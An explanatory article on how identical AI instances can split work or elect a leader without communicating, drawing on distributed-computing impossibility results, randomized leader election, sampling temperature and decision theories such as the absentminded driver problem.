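# How Identical AI Instances Can Divide Work and Avoid Conflicts Without Communicating

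## What is hard about splitting work among identical AI instances?

Developers often run several copies, or instances, of one AI model at once. Each instance has its own context, meaning the text it has received and produced so far, and can't see what the others are doing. Instances that start with the same weights, instructions and inputs tend to pick the same task or try to use the same file, so the extra copies add cost without getting more done. Symmetry breaking is any process by which identical instances come to act differently. Computer scientists have studied it since about 1980 in networks of processors that all run the same program. Game theorists study a related problem, anti-coordination, in which players succeed by choosing different options. Instances could usually avoid these conflicts by sending each other messages, but Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory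 of Scene* that a communication channel between robots or vehicles can be costly, unreliable or against policy.

The smallest case has two instances and two tasks, A and B. Each instance chooses one task without seeing the other's choice. The pair earns a reward of 1 if it covers both tasks and 0 otherwise. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

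Let *a* be the probability that an instance chooses A. Because the instances are identical, *a* is the same for both. The first instance takes A and the second takes B with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse assignment is equally likely, so the pair succeeds with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). A deterministic instance always makes the same choice, so *a* is 0 or 1 and the two always collide. The success rate is highest at *a* = 1/2, where it is only 50%. A strong preference for one task lowers it to 18% at *a* = 0.9 and about 2% at *a* = 0.99.

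The game is easy for two different agents. Fu and colleagues work in reinforcement learning, where programmers commonly train one network and install it in every agent. They show that two agents with separate policies can learn a perfect solution, in which one always takes A and the other always takes B. Identical instances can use only symmetric strategies, in which every instance follows the same rule, though that rule may include random choice. A more capable model does not by itself raise the 50% ceiling, because both instances' reasoning improves equally. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about a more general version of the game, in which the ceiling depends on the number of instances and options and holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature.

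### Why equal inputs can give unequal outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats. When the model works as an agent, the surrounding program reads the finished text as an action, such as a database query or a file edit.

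Operators can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token. At zero, most software takes that token without a draw.

The scores come from fixed arithmetic on the weights and the context, so equal inputs give equal probabilities. The outputs can still differ because each instance normally makes its own random draw from those probabilities. Random bits that each instance draws for itself are called private randomness. In practice, they come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called a seed. If two instances have the same seed and everything else is equal, they make the same draws and write the same text, so this shared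 randomness does not help them act differently.

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose two instances of that agent draw independently. The chance that they match is the sum of the squared probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Instances match | Instances differ |
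|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% | 68% |

Raising the temperature makes the instances choose different actions more often, but it does so by making every unlikely action more likely, including bad ones. The chance of denying the request outright rises from 0.1% to about 8%.

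Real agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and many different passages of reasoning can lead to the same action. The probability of an action is the total probability of all the passages that lead to it. This total is the same for identical instances, and it can be close to 1 even when no two transcripts look alike. Differently worded transcripts are therefore poor evidence that the instances will choose different actions.

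Identical instances compute equal probabilities only up to small numerical errors. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different score and occasionally a different top token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in current systems, where a prompt can yield one text when the server processes it alone and another when it shares a batch.

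This accidental noise does little to separate identical instances. All 1,000 texts about Feynman agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Two texts picked at random would differ there less than 2% of the time, and only in how they phrased his birthplace. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in the probabilities themselves and found it significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. So the noise has the least effect when all the instances strongly prefer the same option, which is when they most need help separating. Engineers can also remove the noise. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

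### Spreading out, meeting, and electing one

It is easy to run together three different things that a group of instances might need to do.

In the XOR game, instances have to spread out by choosing different options. For example, when two instances look at a list of two bugs, the team gains most if each fixes a different one. A collision occurs when two or more instances choose an option that only one of them should take.

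Meeting is the opposite of splitting work, because the instances need to make the same choice. For example, suppose two instances each write half of a program, and each has to decide how its half will store dates. Either of two formats works, as long as both halves use the same one.

Leader election means ending with exactly one instance in a special role. Aspnes's *Leader election* gives the standard definition from distributed computing, in which a single process declares itself leader and the others declare themselves non-leaders. For example, if two instances notice that a customer never received a refund, exactly one of them should send the money, because two payments would waste money and none would leave the customer without a refund.

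With two instances, electing a leader is equivalent to the XOR game, with "send" and "don't send" in place of tasks A and B. With three instances, the two problems differ. If three identical instances choose at random among three tasks, they cover all three at most 2/9 of the time (22%). If each volunteers as leader with probability 1/3, exactly one volunteers 4/9 of the time (44%). Even after a leader is elected, the two followers are still identical to each other and can choose the same remaining task.

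Determinism stops identical instances from choosing different options, but it is ideal when they need to choose the same one. Two deterministic instances with the same inputs compute the same date format every time. Yuan and colleagues state the conflict between these two goals precisely. Suppose two instances choose independently, and define the overlap of their probability distributions as the sum, over all options, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The chance that they choose the same option can never exceed this overlap, and they are certain to choose different options only if the overlap is zero. Identical instances have the same distribution, so their overlap is 1. Any reduction in the overlap lowers the upper limit on the chance that they choose the same option by the same amount.

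The same trade-off appears in experiments. Yuan and colleagues ran two instances of a Qwen model whose prompts differed only in a role label, Leader or Follower. The pair had ten steps to collect eight targets. In one setting a target counted only if exactly one instance selected it, and in the other only if both selected it in the same step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the pair completed 40.7% of the episodes that required separation and 96.7% of those that required meeting. When the prompt told each instance to predict its partner and respond to the prediction, success at separating rose to 72.7% and success at meeting fell to 86.7%. Raising the temperature also separated the instances on some steps but lowered success where they had to meet. The instances could see each other's past actions, so these figures measure recovery from collisions as well as avoidance of them.

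Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed that feedback by having copies of a model play a single round, and found much the same split. Several smaller open-weight models did well in games that reward matching but came close to the worst possible score in games that reward differing. It is therefore doubtful that any one prompt or setting improves coordination in general, and whoever chooses one first has to know whether the task rewards matching or differing.

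### Where a difference can come from

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, observe that when agents share one policy and receive equivalent observations, the policy itself cannot be what makes them differ. Something else has to, and there are not many candidates:

- Private randomness can separate instances because their draws may come out differently.
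- An instance identifier, a number or string that differs between instances and that each can read, lets the instance with the lowest number act first, which *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes as a more direct method than flipping coins.
- Position or start time can distinguish instances, as when one sits at the hub of a star-shaped network (an example from the lecture notes *Leader Election*) or starts an hour late and finds half the work finished.
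- The environment can serve one request before another through an atomic operation, an action on shared storage that the system completes for one requester before it considers the next.

Without any of these, deterministic instances keep taking the same actions at the same time indefinitely. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this in 1980 for anonymous networks, where processors run the same program and have no names or numbers.

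Conventions do not create differences between instances, though people often propose them as if they did. A convention is a rule that everyone expects everyone to follow, such as "the lower number takes the first task". Two instances without numbers can't use this rule, because neither can tell whether it applies. If they are numbered 1 and 2 and read the task list in the same order, the rule divides the work completely. Both instances still follow the same rule, but each applies it to a different number.

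Instances can also fail to divide work when they differ but no convention connects the difference to the work. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the labels Leader and Follower distinguished the two instances but didn't reserve a target for either. At temperature zero, a pair with these labels completed no episode that required separation, the same result as a pair with identical prompts. Such role labels also need a rule about what a Leader takes.

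Instances that take turns can't collide, because each one sees what is left before it chooses. But someone has to go first, and Patil and colleagues point out that for agents with no distinguishing features, agreeing on an order is the original problem again.

### What counts as communication

Patil and colleagues solve the XOR game perfectly with a method in which every agent privately draws a random number and then broadcasts it. The agents take different roles based on the order of their numbers. Even a broadcast this short is a message, so the result does not apply to instances that have to choose without communicating. Methods without the broadcast stayed at about 50% in the same game.

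Instances can use a number that an operator writes into each prompt, or a convention they all learned in training, without communicating with each other. Both are in place before any instance chooses, and nothing passes between instances afterwards.

It is harder to say whether instances that share files are communicating. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having sixteen instances of the model Claude write a compiler together with no central coordinator. An instance claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to pick another. Git's refusal is a case of the environment serving one request first. But the file stays in the folder, where any later instance can read it and learn that the task is taken, and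 that is close to a message. Carlini seems to agree, writing that the project had no "other method for communication between agents". The second instance also learns from git's refusal alone that another instance claimed the task first, although that instance sent it nothing.

A readable lock file is therefore a borderline case, and success with one does not show that instances can split work without communicating. A lock file also doesn't guarantee a sensible split. When Carlini's instances moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, all sixteen hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

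## Why can identical deterministic programs not elect a leader?

Messages alone do not make identical programs behave differently. Angluin proved in 1980 that processors cannot elect a leader if they run the same deterministic program, have no names and occupy equivalent positions in the network, even if they can exchange as many messages as they like. Instances that send no messages face a harder version of the same problem.

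### The proof for a ring of four

Four processors are arranged in a circle, each wired to the processors on its left and right. They work in rounds, on a common clock. In each round, every processor sends a message along each wire, receives its neighbours' messages and updates its state, which is the full content of its memory. The program is deterministic, so a processor's state determines the messages it sends, and its state and incoming messages together determine its next state.

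The proof follows the ring through one round:

1. All four processors begin in the same state.
2. Equal states send equal messages, so every processor sends some message X to its left and some message Y to its right.
3. Every processor therefore receives Y from its left-hand neighbour and X from its right-hand neighbour.
4. Equal states that receive equal messages turn into equal states, so all four processors still match when the round ends.
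5. The next round also begins with equal states, so steps 2 to 4 apply to it and to every round after it.

If one processor declares itself leader in some round, the other three do the same because they are in the same state, so the ring has four leaders. James Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes the same outcome, with all the processors becoming leader at the same time. If no processor ever declares itself leader, the ring has none.

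The argument holds for any ring of two or more processors. It also holds however good the program is, as does the 50% ceiling in the XOR game. Telling the processors how many of them there are doesn't help, because they all store the same number.

Real processors do not usually run in lockstep, but an algorithm that must always work has to work even when they happen to, and the proof shows that it then fails. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a version of the proof for networks without a common clock. If one processor in a symmetric ring can take a step, all the others can take the same step, which leaves the ring symmetric again. The ring can therefore run forever without producing exactly one leader.

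Identical programs can sometimes elect a leader if something, such as a scheduler or an atomic operation, forces them to act one at a time. In *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Boldi, Shammah and colleagues consider a model in which a scheduler lets only one processor act at a time, and that processor can read its neighbours' current states. Two linked processors can then elect a leader. The first to act sees that its neighbour is unmarked and marks itself A. The second sees the A and marks itself B.

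Even a scheduler that runs one processor at a time can't guarantee a leader in a ring of four. It may run one processor and then the one directly opposite. These two are not neighbours, so the second reads what the first read and ends in the same state. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe Angluin's argument this way, with opposite processors always matching. According to Boldi and colleagues, Angluin's condition rules out every ring of composite length, and James Burns and Jan Pachl later showed that rings of prime length can elect a leader when processors run one at a time.

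### When the shape of the network helps

The same proof covers any network in which every processor is equivalent to at least one other. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* calls two processors equivalent if they run the same code and each neighbour of one corresponds to an equivalent neighbour of the other. If equivalent processors start in the same state, they can stay in the same state forever, so election is impossible in such a network.

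Three identical processors in a line can elect a leader, because only the middle one has two neighbours and the rule "whoever has two neighbours is leader" always picks it. Four in a line cannot, because reversing the line swaps the two ends and swaps the two middle processors. If every processor knows which direction is left, reversing the line no longer gives the same network, and each processor can identify itself by its distance from the left end.

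*Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (Chang, Chen and Zhou, 2025) extends this contrast to trees, which are networks without loops. The processors can send only empty pulses, which may take any length of time to arrive. If the processors know the tree's shape, they can elect a leader unless some wire divides the tree into two mirror-image halves. On a line of five, the method amounts to repeatedly removing the outermost processors until only the middle one is left. On a line of four, this leaves two middle processors that mirror each other.

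For trees with mirror-image halves, Chang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that uses private randomness and always stops can succeed more than half the time. The smallest such tree is two processors joined by one wire. Even with any number of pulses between them, these processors do no better than the two instances in the XOR game, which cannot communicate. So a channel between instances is not enough to beat 50%, and what the channel can carry also matters.

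### What a processor can learn from its view

Masafumi Yamashita and Tiko Kameda gave the exact condition for deterministic election in general networks. They assume that each processor numbers its own wires 0, 1, 2 and so on. These port numbers are arbitrary, and a wire may have a different number at each end.

In the first round, a processor can learn how many wires each neighbour has and the port numbers at both ends of each connecting wire. In the second round, it can learn the same about its neighbours' neighbours. *Knowledge, Level of Symmetry, and Time of Leader Election* (Fusco and Pelc, 2018) defines a processor's view as the tree of all paths that start from it, each written as a sequence of port numbers. After *t* rounds, a processor can know at most its view to depth *t*.

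A view contains less information than a map of the network. Suppose every processor in a ring calls its left wire 0 and its right wire 1. A message that travels four steps to the right reaches a processor that looks like the sender. This processor is the sender itself in a ring of four, but the processor opposite it in a ring of eight. The paths are the same in both rings, so no processor can tell from its view which ring it is in.

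By Yamashita and Kameda's condition, a deterministic algorithm can elect a leader exactly when all the processors have different views. As Fusco and Pelc explain, it is enough for one processor to have a view that no other has. Every view in a given network occurs the same number of times, so if one view occurs only once, they all do.

The line of three is consistent with this, because port numbers give all three processors different views even though the two ends look alike. The middle processor numbers its wires 0 and 1, and each end can learn in one round which wire it is on.

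When the views differ, the processors can elect a leader by comparing them. In a network of *n* processors, any difference between two views appears by depth *n* − 1. The processors exchange what they know until they have enough information to compare the views, then sort the views in a fixed order and make the processor with the smallest view the leader. They must know either the number of processors or the diameter, which is the largest number of steps between any two of them. Fusco and Pelc report that without either figure, no single algorithm can elect a leader in every network where election is possible.

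Some port numberings can also distinguish processors whose positions are otherwise equivalent. Yamashita and Kameda (1996), in *Computing on anonymous networks. II. Decision and membership problems*, therefore base their analysis on symmetricity, the largest number of processors that can share one view under the least helpful numbering. A leader-election algorithm can work for every numbering only if symmetricity is 1.

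A unique position in a network doesn't guarantee that a processor can become leader. Boldi and colleagues give an example of a network in which one processor can't be exchanged for any other without changing the network, yet no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader. An observer with a map can pick out that processor, but the processors' own views don't show the difference.

Boldi and colleagues prove that synchronous processors cannot be sure of electing a leader even in a complete network, where every processor has a direct wire to every other. This holds for any number of processors above one, with or without port numbers.

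### Two groups with no common factor

The complete bipartite network is a more surprising case. Its processors form two groups, and each processor is wired to every processor in the other group and to none in its own. Boldi and colleagues show that when the groups differ in size, processors with port numbers can always elect a leader if the two sizes have no common factor above 1. They also show that if the sizes do have such a factor, some port numbering makes election impossible.

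A network can elect a leader from two processors, P and Q, even though both have the same three neighbours. Each neighbour sends a vote along its lowest-numbered wire, which leads to either P or Q. Three votes can't divide evenly between two candidates, so one receives at least two and becomes leader.

With a group of two and a group of four, the votes can split two and two. No cleverer scheme avoids the problem, because with port numbers, all sets of indistinguishable processors have the same size. When the two groups differ in size, their members have different numbers of wires, so no set can include processors from both groups. The size of the sets must therefore divide both group sizes. For groups of two and three, it can only be 1, so every processor is distinguishable. For groups of two and four, it can be 2, in which case each processor is indistinguishable from one other.

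### Starting at different times

Different start times can also separate identical programs, though less reliably than one might expect. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, Pelc and Yadav, 2020) studies identical radio nodes where only differences in start time can break the symmetry. In each round, a node either transmits or listens, and a listening node receives a message only if exactly one neighbour transmits. If all the nodes start together, they all transmit or all listen in every round, so no message ever gets through.

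Two nodes that start several rounds apart can elect a leader. The node that starts first transmits, and its message wakes the other. If both follow the rule "lead if you woke up by yourself", only the first becomes leader.

Electing a leader is harder in larger networks because several nodes may start at the same time and drown out each other's transmissions. Miller and colleagues give a procedure that determines whether election is possible, given the full network and all the start times. It groups nodes with identical histories and gives each group its own time slot for transmitting. It then splits any group whose members have received different things. If a group shrinks to one node, that node can lead. If the splitting stops while every group still has at least two nodes, election is impossible.

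For every pattern of start times that makes electing a leader possible, there is an algorithm designed for that pattern, but no single algorithm works for all of them, even with only four nodes. To rely on staggered starts, someone therefore has to know the pattern in advance and write an algorithm for it.

The nodes in this model have no common clock, so a difference in start time affects their behaviour only by changing what they receive. Likewise, starting an AI instance an hour late does not change its behaviour if it can't read the time, receives no messages and finds no trace of the others' work.

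### Electing a leader with random names

Private randomness removes the obstacle, as long as the processors can also compare results. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh devised the standard algorithm for a ring of known size. Fokkink and Pang, in *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings*, present it as a contest between random names:

1. Every processor draws a random number as its name for this round.
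2. It sends the name around the ring with a counter that goes up by one at each step.
3. Processors with a lower name than someone else's drop out and only pass on messages from then on.
4. If exactly one processor has the highest name, it becomes leader.
5. If several share the highest name, they draw new names and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose four processors draw 3, 1, 3 and 2. The second and fourth drop out. The first and third tie, so they draw again. If they now draw 2 and 4, the third becomes leader.

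*Synchronous Leader Election Protocol*, a case study for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic algorithms, describes one of several variants. The processor with the highest name that no other processor drew becomes the leader. If no processor drew a unique name, they all draw again.

Itai and Rodeh's simplest version doesn't use names. When *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and each candidate sends a token around the ring. Every processor counts the tokens. If there is one, the election is over. If there are several, only the candidates continue, and if there are none, the same processors try again. Two processors need two of these phases on average, and the average approaches only about 2.44 as the ring grows. But each phase takes longer in a larger ring because the tokens travel further.

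#### Why the processors must know the ring's size

A processor in this contest needs to recognise its own message when it comes back. It can't rely on the name in the message, because another processor may have drawn the same one. In a ring of four, a message whose counter reads four must have gone all the way round, so it is back at its sender. A processor that doesn't know the ring's size can't use the counter to tell whether a message is its own.

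This limit applies to all such algorithms. Suppose an algorithm does not use the ring's size, and that with certain random draws it stops with one leader in a ring of four. If two copies of that ring are joined into a ring of eight, the processors in each half may by chance make the same draws as those in the ring of four. Every processor then receives exactly what its counterpart in the smaller ring received, so the ring of eight stops with two leaders.

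This chance may be tiny in a ring of eight, but it grows with the size of the ring. A very long ring contains many separate stretches, and the algorithm fails if just one of them repeats the small ring's draws. If each stretch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that none of 5,000 stretches does is below 1%. Itai and Rodeh use this reasoning to prove that if the ring can have any size, no algorithm that stops can find the size with any guaranteed probability of success. The same limit applies to electing a leader, since a leader could measure the ring by sending one message around it.

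Itai and Rodeh show that the processors don't need the exact size of the ring, only a number *N* such that the size is at least *N* and less than 2*N*. Each candidate sends a signal that travels *N* − 1 steps, too few for it to return to its sender. If there are two candidates, one must be within *N* − 1 steps of the other, so at least one receives a signal and detects the other candidate. It can then alert the whole ring, and the election starts again.

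#### Why there is no deadline

The algorithm ends with probability 1, but it isn't guaranteed to end by any particular time. Suppose two processors settle the election by each drawing random bits until their bits differ. The probability that they are still tied is 1/1,024 after ten draws and about one in a million after twenty, and it never reaches zero.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* uses Angluin's theorem to show that no other algorithm can do better. If a randomized algorithm always elected one leader within 100 rounds, it would have to succeed even when every processor drew the same bits. Writing those bits into the program in advance would then produce a deterministic algorithm that elects a leader in a symmetric ring, which is impossible.

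If the processors draw names from a large enough range and don't check for ties, they can stop after one trip around the ring, with a small chance of ending up with two leaders. Designers therefore have to choose between a fixed finishing time and a guarantee of exactly one leader.

### When instances share a seed

Itai and Rodeh assume that every processor has its own random number generator. In *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021), Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker ask what happens when some processors receive the same random bits. They point out that this occurs in practice, since earlier researchers had found more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices with the same randomly generated keys for SSH, a remote-login system.

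Fraigniaud and colleagues sort the processors into groups by random source, so that everyone in a group receives the same bits. The processors are otherwise identical, never fail and work in synchronous rounds. The answer depends on how they communicate:

- If everyone posts unsigned messages to a shared board, the processors can eventually elect a leader exactly when at least one source serves a single processor.
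- If every pair has a private channel, they can eventually elect a leader under every port numbering exactly when the group sizes have no common factor above 1.

"Eventually" means that the probability of having elected a leader approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. If the assignment of random sources doesn't meet the condition, the probability stays at zero however long the algorithm runs (with private channels, this is true for at least one port numbering).

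With a shared board, two processors that share a source of bits also read the same board, so they always remain in the same state and neither can be the only leader. A processor with its own source will eventually draw a sequence that no other processor has, and everyone can see this on the board and accept it as leader. If there are ten sources and one serves a single processor, the probability that its sequence still matches another after ten bits is below 1%.

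Private channels make it possible to elect a leader in more cases because they lead to different processors. Suppose each member of a group of two asks a processor in a group of three to be its partner. If both ask the same processor, it accepts one and the other asks again. Once both have partners, the one processor left over in the larger group becomes leader. With other group sizes, the processors repeat this pairing, each time reducing the larger group by the size of the smaller one. This is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of the group sizes, and it ends with a single processor only if that divisor is 1.

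Applied to sixteen AI instances that are alike except for their seeds, the two conditions give these results:

| Instances on each seed | Shared board | Private channels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 8 and 8 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 9 and 7 | Impossible | Possible |
| 15 and 1 | Possible | Possible |

The first row applies when an operator sets the same fixed seed for all the instances, perhaps to make results reproducible. The instances then all make the same random draws, so Angluin's proof applies to them as it does to deterministic programs. They may still appear to choose at random, because the seed produces varied text from one prompt to the next.

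Changing one seed makes a leader possible, as the last row shows. But it doesn't divide the work, because the other fifteen instances still act alike until the leader tells them what to do.

### Instances that send no messages

Angluin's impossibility result also applies to instances that send no messages, because sending none is a special case of being allowed to send them. The proof for them doesn't need to go round by round, because they receive nothing after the start that could make their states differ.

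Most of the positive results depend on messages, so they do not hold when processors can't communicate. Without messages, a processor's view stops at depth zero, so it contains only what the processor could read at the start. The line of three still has a leader, because the middle processor can count its own wires. An AI instance could similarly follow the rule "lead if your instructions list two partners" if the others' instructions list only one. The bipartite network no longer has a leader, because P and Q can't receive votes.

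Private randomness is also less useful when instances can't communicate. The random-name contest works because processors find out about ties and draw again. Without communication, instances get only one draw and never learn the result.

Avoiding ties doesn't solve this. If sixteen instances each draw a random 64-bit number, the chance that any two match is less than one in a hundred quadrillion, but no instance can determine from its own number whether it is the highest. Each instance could become leader if its number is above some threshold, but then each would lead with a fixed probability, and there could be several leaders or none. Besides breaking the symmetry, the instances need a way to use their differences to choose exactly one leader, and the algorithms above use messages for this.

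### A different impossibility theorem

Angluin's theorem is easily confused with a more famous one that Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published in 1985. Their theorem is about consensus, in which processors start with different proposals and must all settle on one. They proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee consensus if messages may take any length of time and even one processor may crash.

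The difficulty there is that a processor waiting for a message can't tell whether the sender has crashed or is just slow. It may wait forever, or it may go ahead and then receive a message showing that others have settled on something else. This difficulty doesn't come from symmetry, and the theorem holds even if every processor has its own name and runs its own program.

Angluin's theorem, by contrast, holds even when nothing crashes and every message arrives on time. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that consensus is easy under those conditions. Identical processors in a ring of known size can pass all the proposals around and adopt the smallest, but they still can't agree on which of them should be leader.

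The two problems also have different remedies. Giving each processor its own number avoids Angluin's theorem but doesn't solve the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson problem. Reliable crash detection makes consensus possible but doesn't distinguish identical processors. Instances that never wait for one another's messages avoid the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson problem, though a crash can still leave a task undone.

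## What should an instance choose when its copies reason the same way?

An instance that can't communicate can still think about its copies before it chooses. In the XOR game this is of limited help because the copies reason the same way. If an instance expects its copy to take task A and so takes B, the copy takes B for the same reason. The pair still does best when each instance picks a task at random with even odds. But some of the best-known theories of rational choice either don't recommend this or can't easily explain why an instance should do it.

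### Copies as one forgetful player

Game theorists can treat the two instances as one player with imperfect recall, who makes the same decision twice and doesn't remember the first time when making it again. In *Mixed and Behavioral Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe a player who sends two proxies into a game with the same strategy. A proxy who arrives doesn't know whether the other is already there. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) credit Isbell with a similar reading from 1957, in which the player is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and follow the same instructions.

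In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, an absentminded driver wants to leave a highway at the second exit, which leads home and is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. No fixed rule gets him home, because he would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. Tossing a coin at each exit gets him 1.25 on average. He does best by exiting with probability 1/3 at each exit, which gets him about 1.33 on average.

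In the XOR game, the forgetful player succeeds by taking A at one visit and B at the other. The success rate is still 2*a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is now the probability of taking A at each visit.

A player with no opponent rarely gains by randomizing. Piccione and Rubinstein give Isbell's proof that this happens only when the player can face the same decision twice without knowing it. If the player faces each decision at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probability of an action, so always or never taking that action does at least as well as randomizing. If the player faces a decision twice, that probability enters the calculation twice, and the payoff can be highest somewhere between 0 and 1, as with 2*a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability of the action.

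### Why the coin must come after the copying

A player with a mixed strategy randomly picks a complete plan at the start and follows it, while a player with a behavioural strategy randomizes separately at each decision. Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can achieve with a behavioural strategy whatever it can achieve with a mixed one, so the distinction hardly matters in most games.

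A forgetful player's score in the XOR game depends on when it randomizes. The player has only two complete plans, "always A" and "always B", and both score 0. Tossing a coin at the outset to choose between them still scores 0, but tossing a coin at each decision scores 1/2 on average.

For AI instances, the outset is any time before they are copied. Suppose a model writes that it has picked task A over task B at random. If the developer then forks the conversation into two instances, both contexts contain that sentence, so both instances take A. If the developer forks the conversation first and each instance then picks at random, they take different tasks half the time.

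The terms "mixed strategy" and "behavioural strategy" can mislead, because two separate players with mixed strategies already draw their actions separately. Two players using the same mixed strategy therefore correspond to one forgetful player using a behavioural strategy.

### What the decision theories recommend

#### Responding to the copy

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects and takes as given whatever the action can't influence. One instance's choice has no effect on its copy, so a causal reasoner estimates the probability *q* that the copy takes A and chooses based on that estimate. Taking A succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and taking B with probability *q*.

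If an instance estimates a probability *q* of 0.9 that its copy will take A, B looks far better. But the copy makes the same estimate and also takes B. An instance that foresees this lowers *q* to 0 and switches to A, and so does its copy. The two keep switching tasks together for as long as they keep thinking.

The swinging can stop at *q* = 1/2, where either task succeeds half the time. But every choice is then equally good, including always taking A, so the theory gives the instance no reason to toss a coin. If both instances break the tie by taking the first task on the list, they collide.

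A defender of causal reasoning can reply that 1/2 is the only self-consistent estimate, because if both instances believed anything else, each would have a reason to act against that belief. The even mix is the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that both can follow without either gaining by changing alone.

This reply explains why the even mix is stable, but a stable strategy can still be bad. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, each needing both taxis. The taxis now have to choose the same group. The even mix is an equilibrium here too, because neither taxi can raise the 50% chance of success while the other tosses a coin. But it is the worst strategy the taxis could share. If both always drove to the same group, they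 would succeed every time.

#### Treating the choice as evidence

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. An instance's own choice is excellent evidence about its copy's choice. Taking A indicates that the copy also takes A, and the same is true of B, so each definite choice has an expected success rate of zero.

Whether the theory can solve this problem depends on what counts as an action. If "toss a coin and obey it" is one of the options, it is the best one, because choosing it is evidence that the copy is tossing a coin too. One objection is that the toss doesn't bind the instance, which must again choose between A and B after the coin lands.

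The evidential reasoner can answer that the toss has changed the evidence. Taking A after heads is evidence only that the copy takes A if it also got heads. The copy may have got tails and taken B, so obeying the coin still has a 50% chance of success. This answer works, but it assumes that an instance that gets tails takes B, which taking A after heads doesn't establish.

#### Choosing a policy in advance

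An instance can also ask which rule would be best for all the copies and then follow it. The best-known version of this approach is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), developed on the forum LessWrong. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it as making the decision one would have liked to commit to beforehand. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that until you learn which copy you are, "You're all your copies at once". On this view, an instance doesn't need to guess what its copy will do. It compares the odds that both copies could use, finds that even odds are best, and draws at random with those odds.

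An instance should make the draw even if it reasons causally. If its copy is tossing a coin, simply taking A also succeeds half the time, so the instance gains nothing by skipping the draw. The copy would also accept any argument for skipping it, and if both skip it and take A, they collide.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* raises the more general worry that agents coordinate poorly when they fix their policies in advance, because they all choose at once without seeing each other's choices. Agents that decide later can at least use past experience to guess what the others will do. This objection is strongest for agents that reason differently. Identical instances don't need to see each other's choices, since each can work out the other's policy by working out its own, and in a single round they have no shared experience to use.

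### Why the driver caused more trouble than the copies

The plan an instance would choose in advance can seem to conflict with its best response to its copies. The absentminded driver problem became famous because the plan that looks best to the driver before he sets out no longer seems best once he is on the road.

Suppose he plans to exit with probability 1/3. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so when he finds himself at an exit, the chance that it is the first is 3/5. Given that chance, 1/3 is no longer the best probability to use at this exit and any later one. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that 5/9 is the only probability he would not want to revise this way, and it earns about 1.19 a trip, compared with 1.33 under his original plan.

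The conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed and considers only what to do at this one. There is a 2/5 probability that this is the second exit, where exiting earns 4, so exiting now is worth 1.6 on average, the same as continuing. He therefore has no reason to depart from his plan, though, like the causal reasoner with a coin-tossing copy, he has no reason to follow it either. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there was never a paradox, because planning and acting involve different considerations that don't contradict each other.

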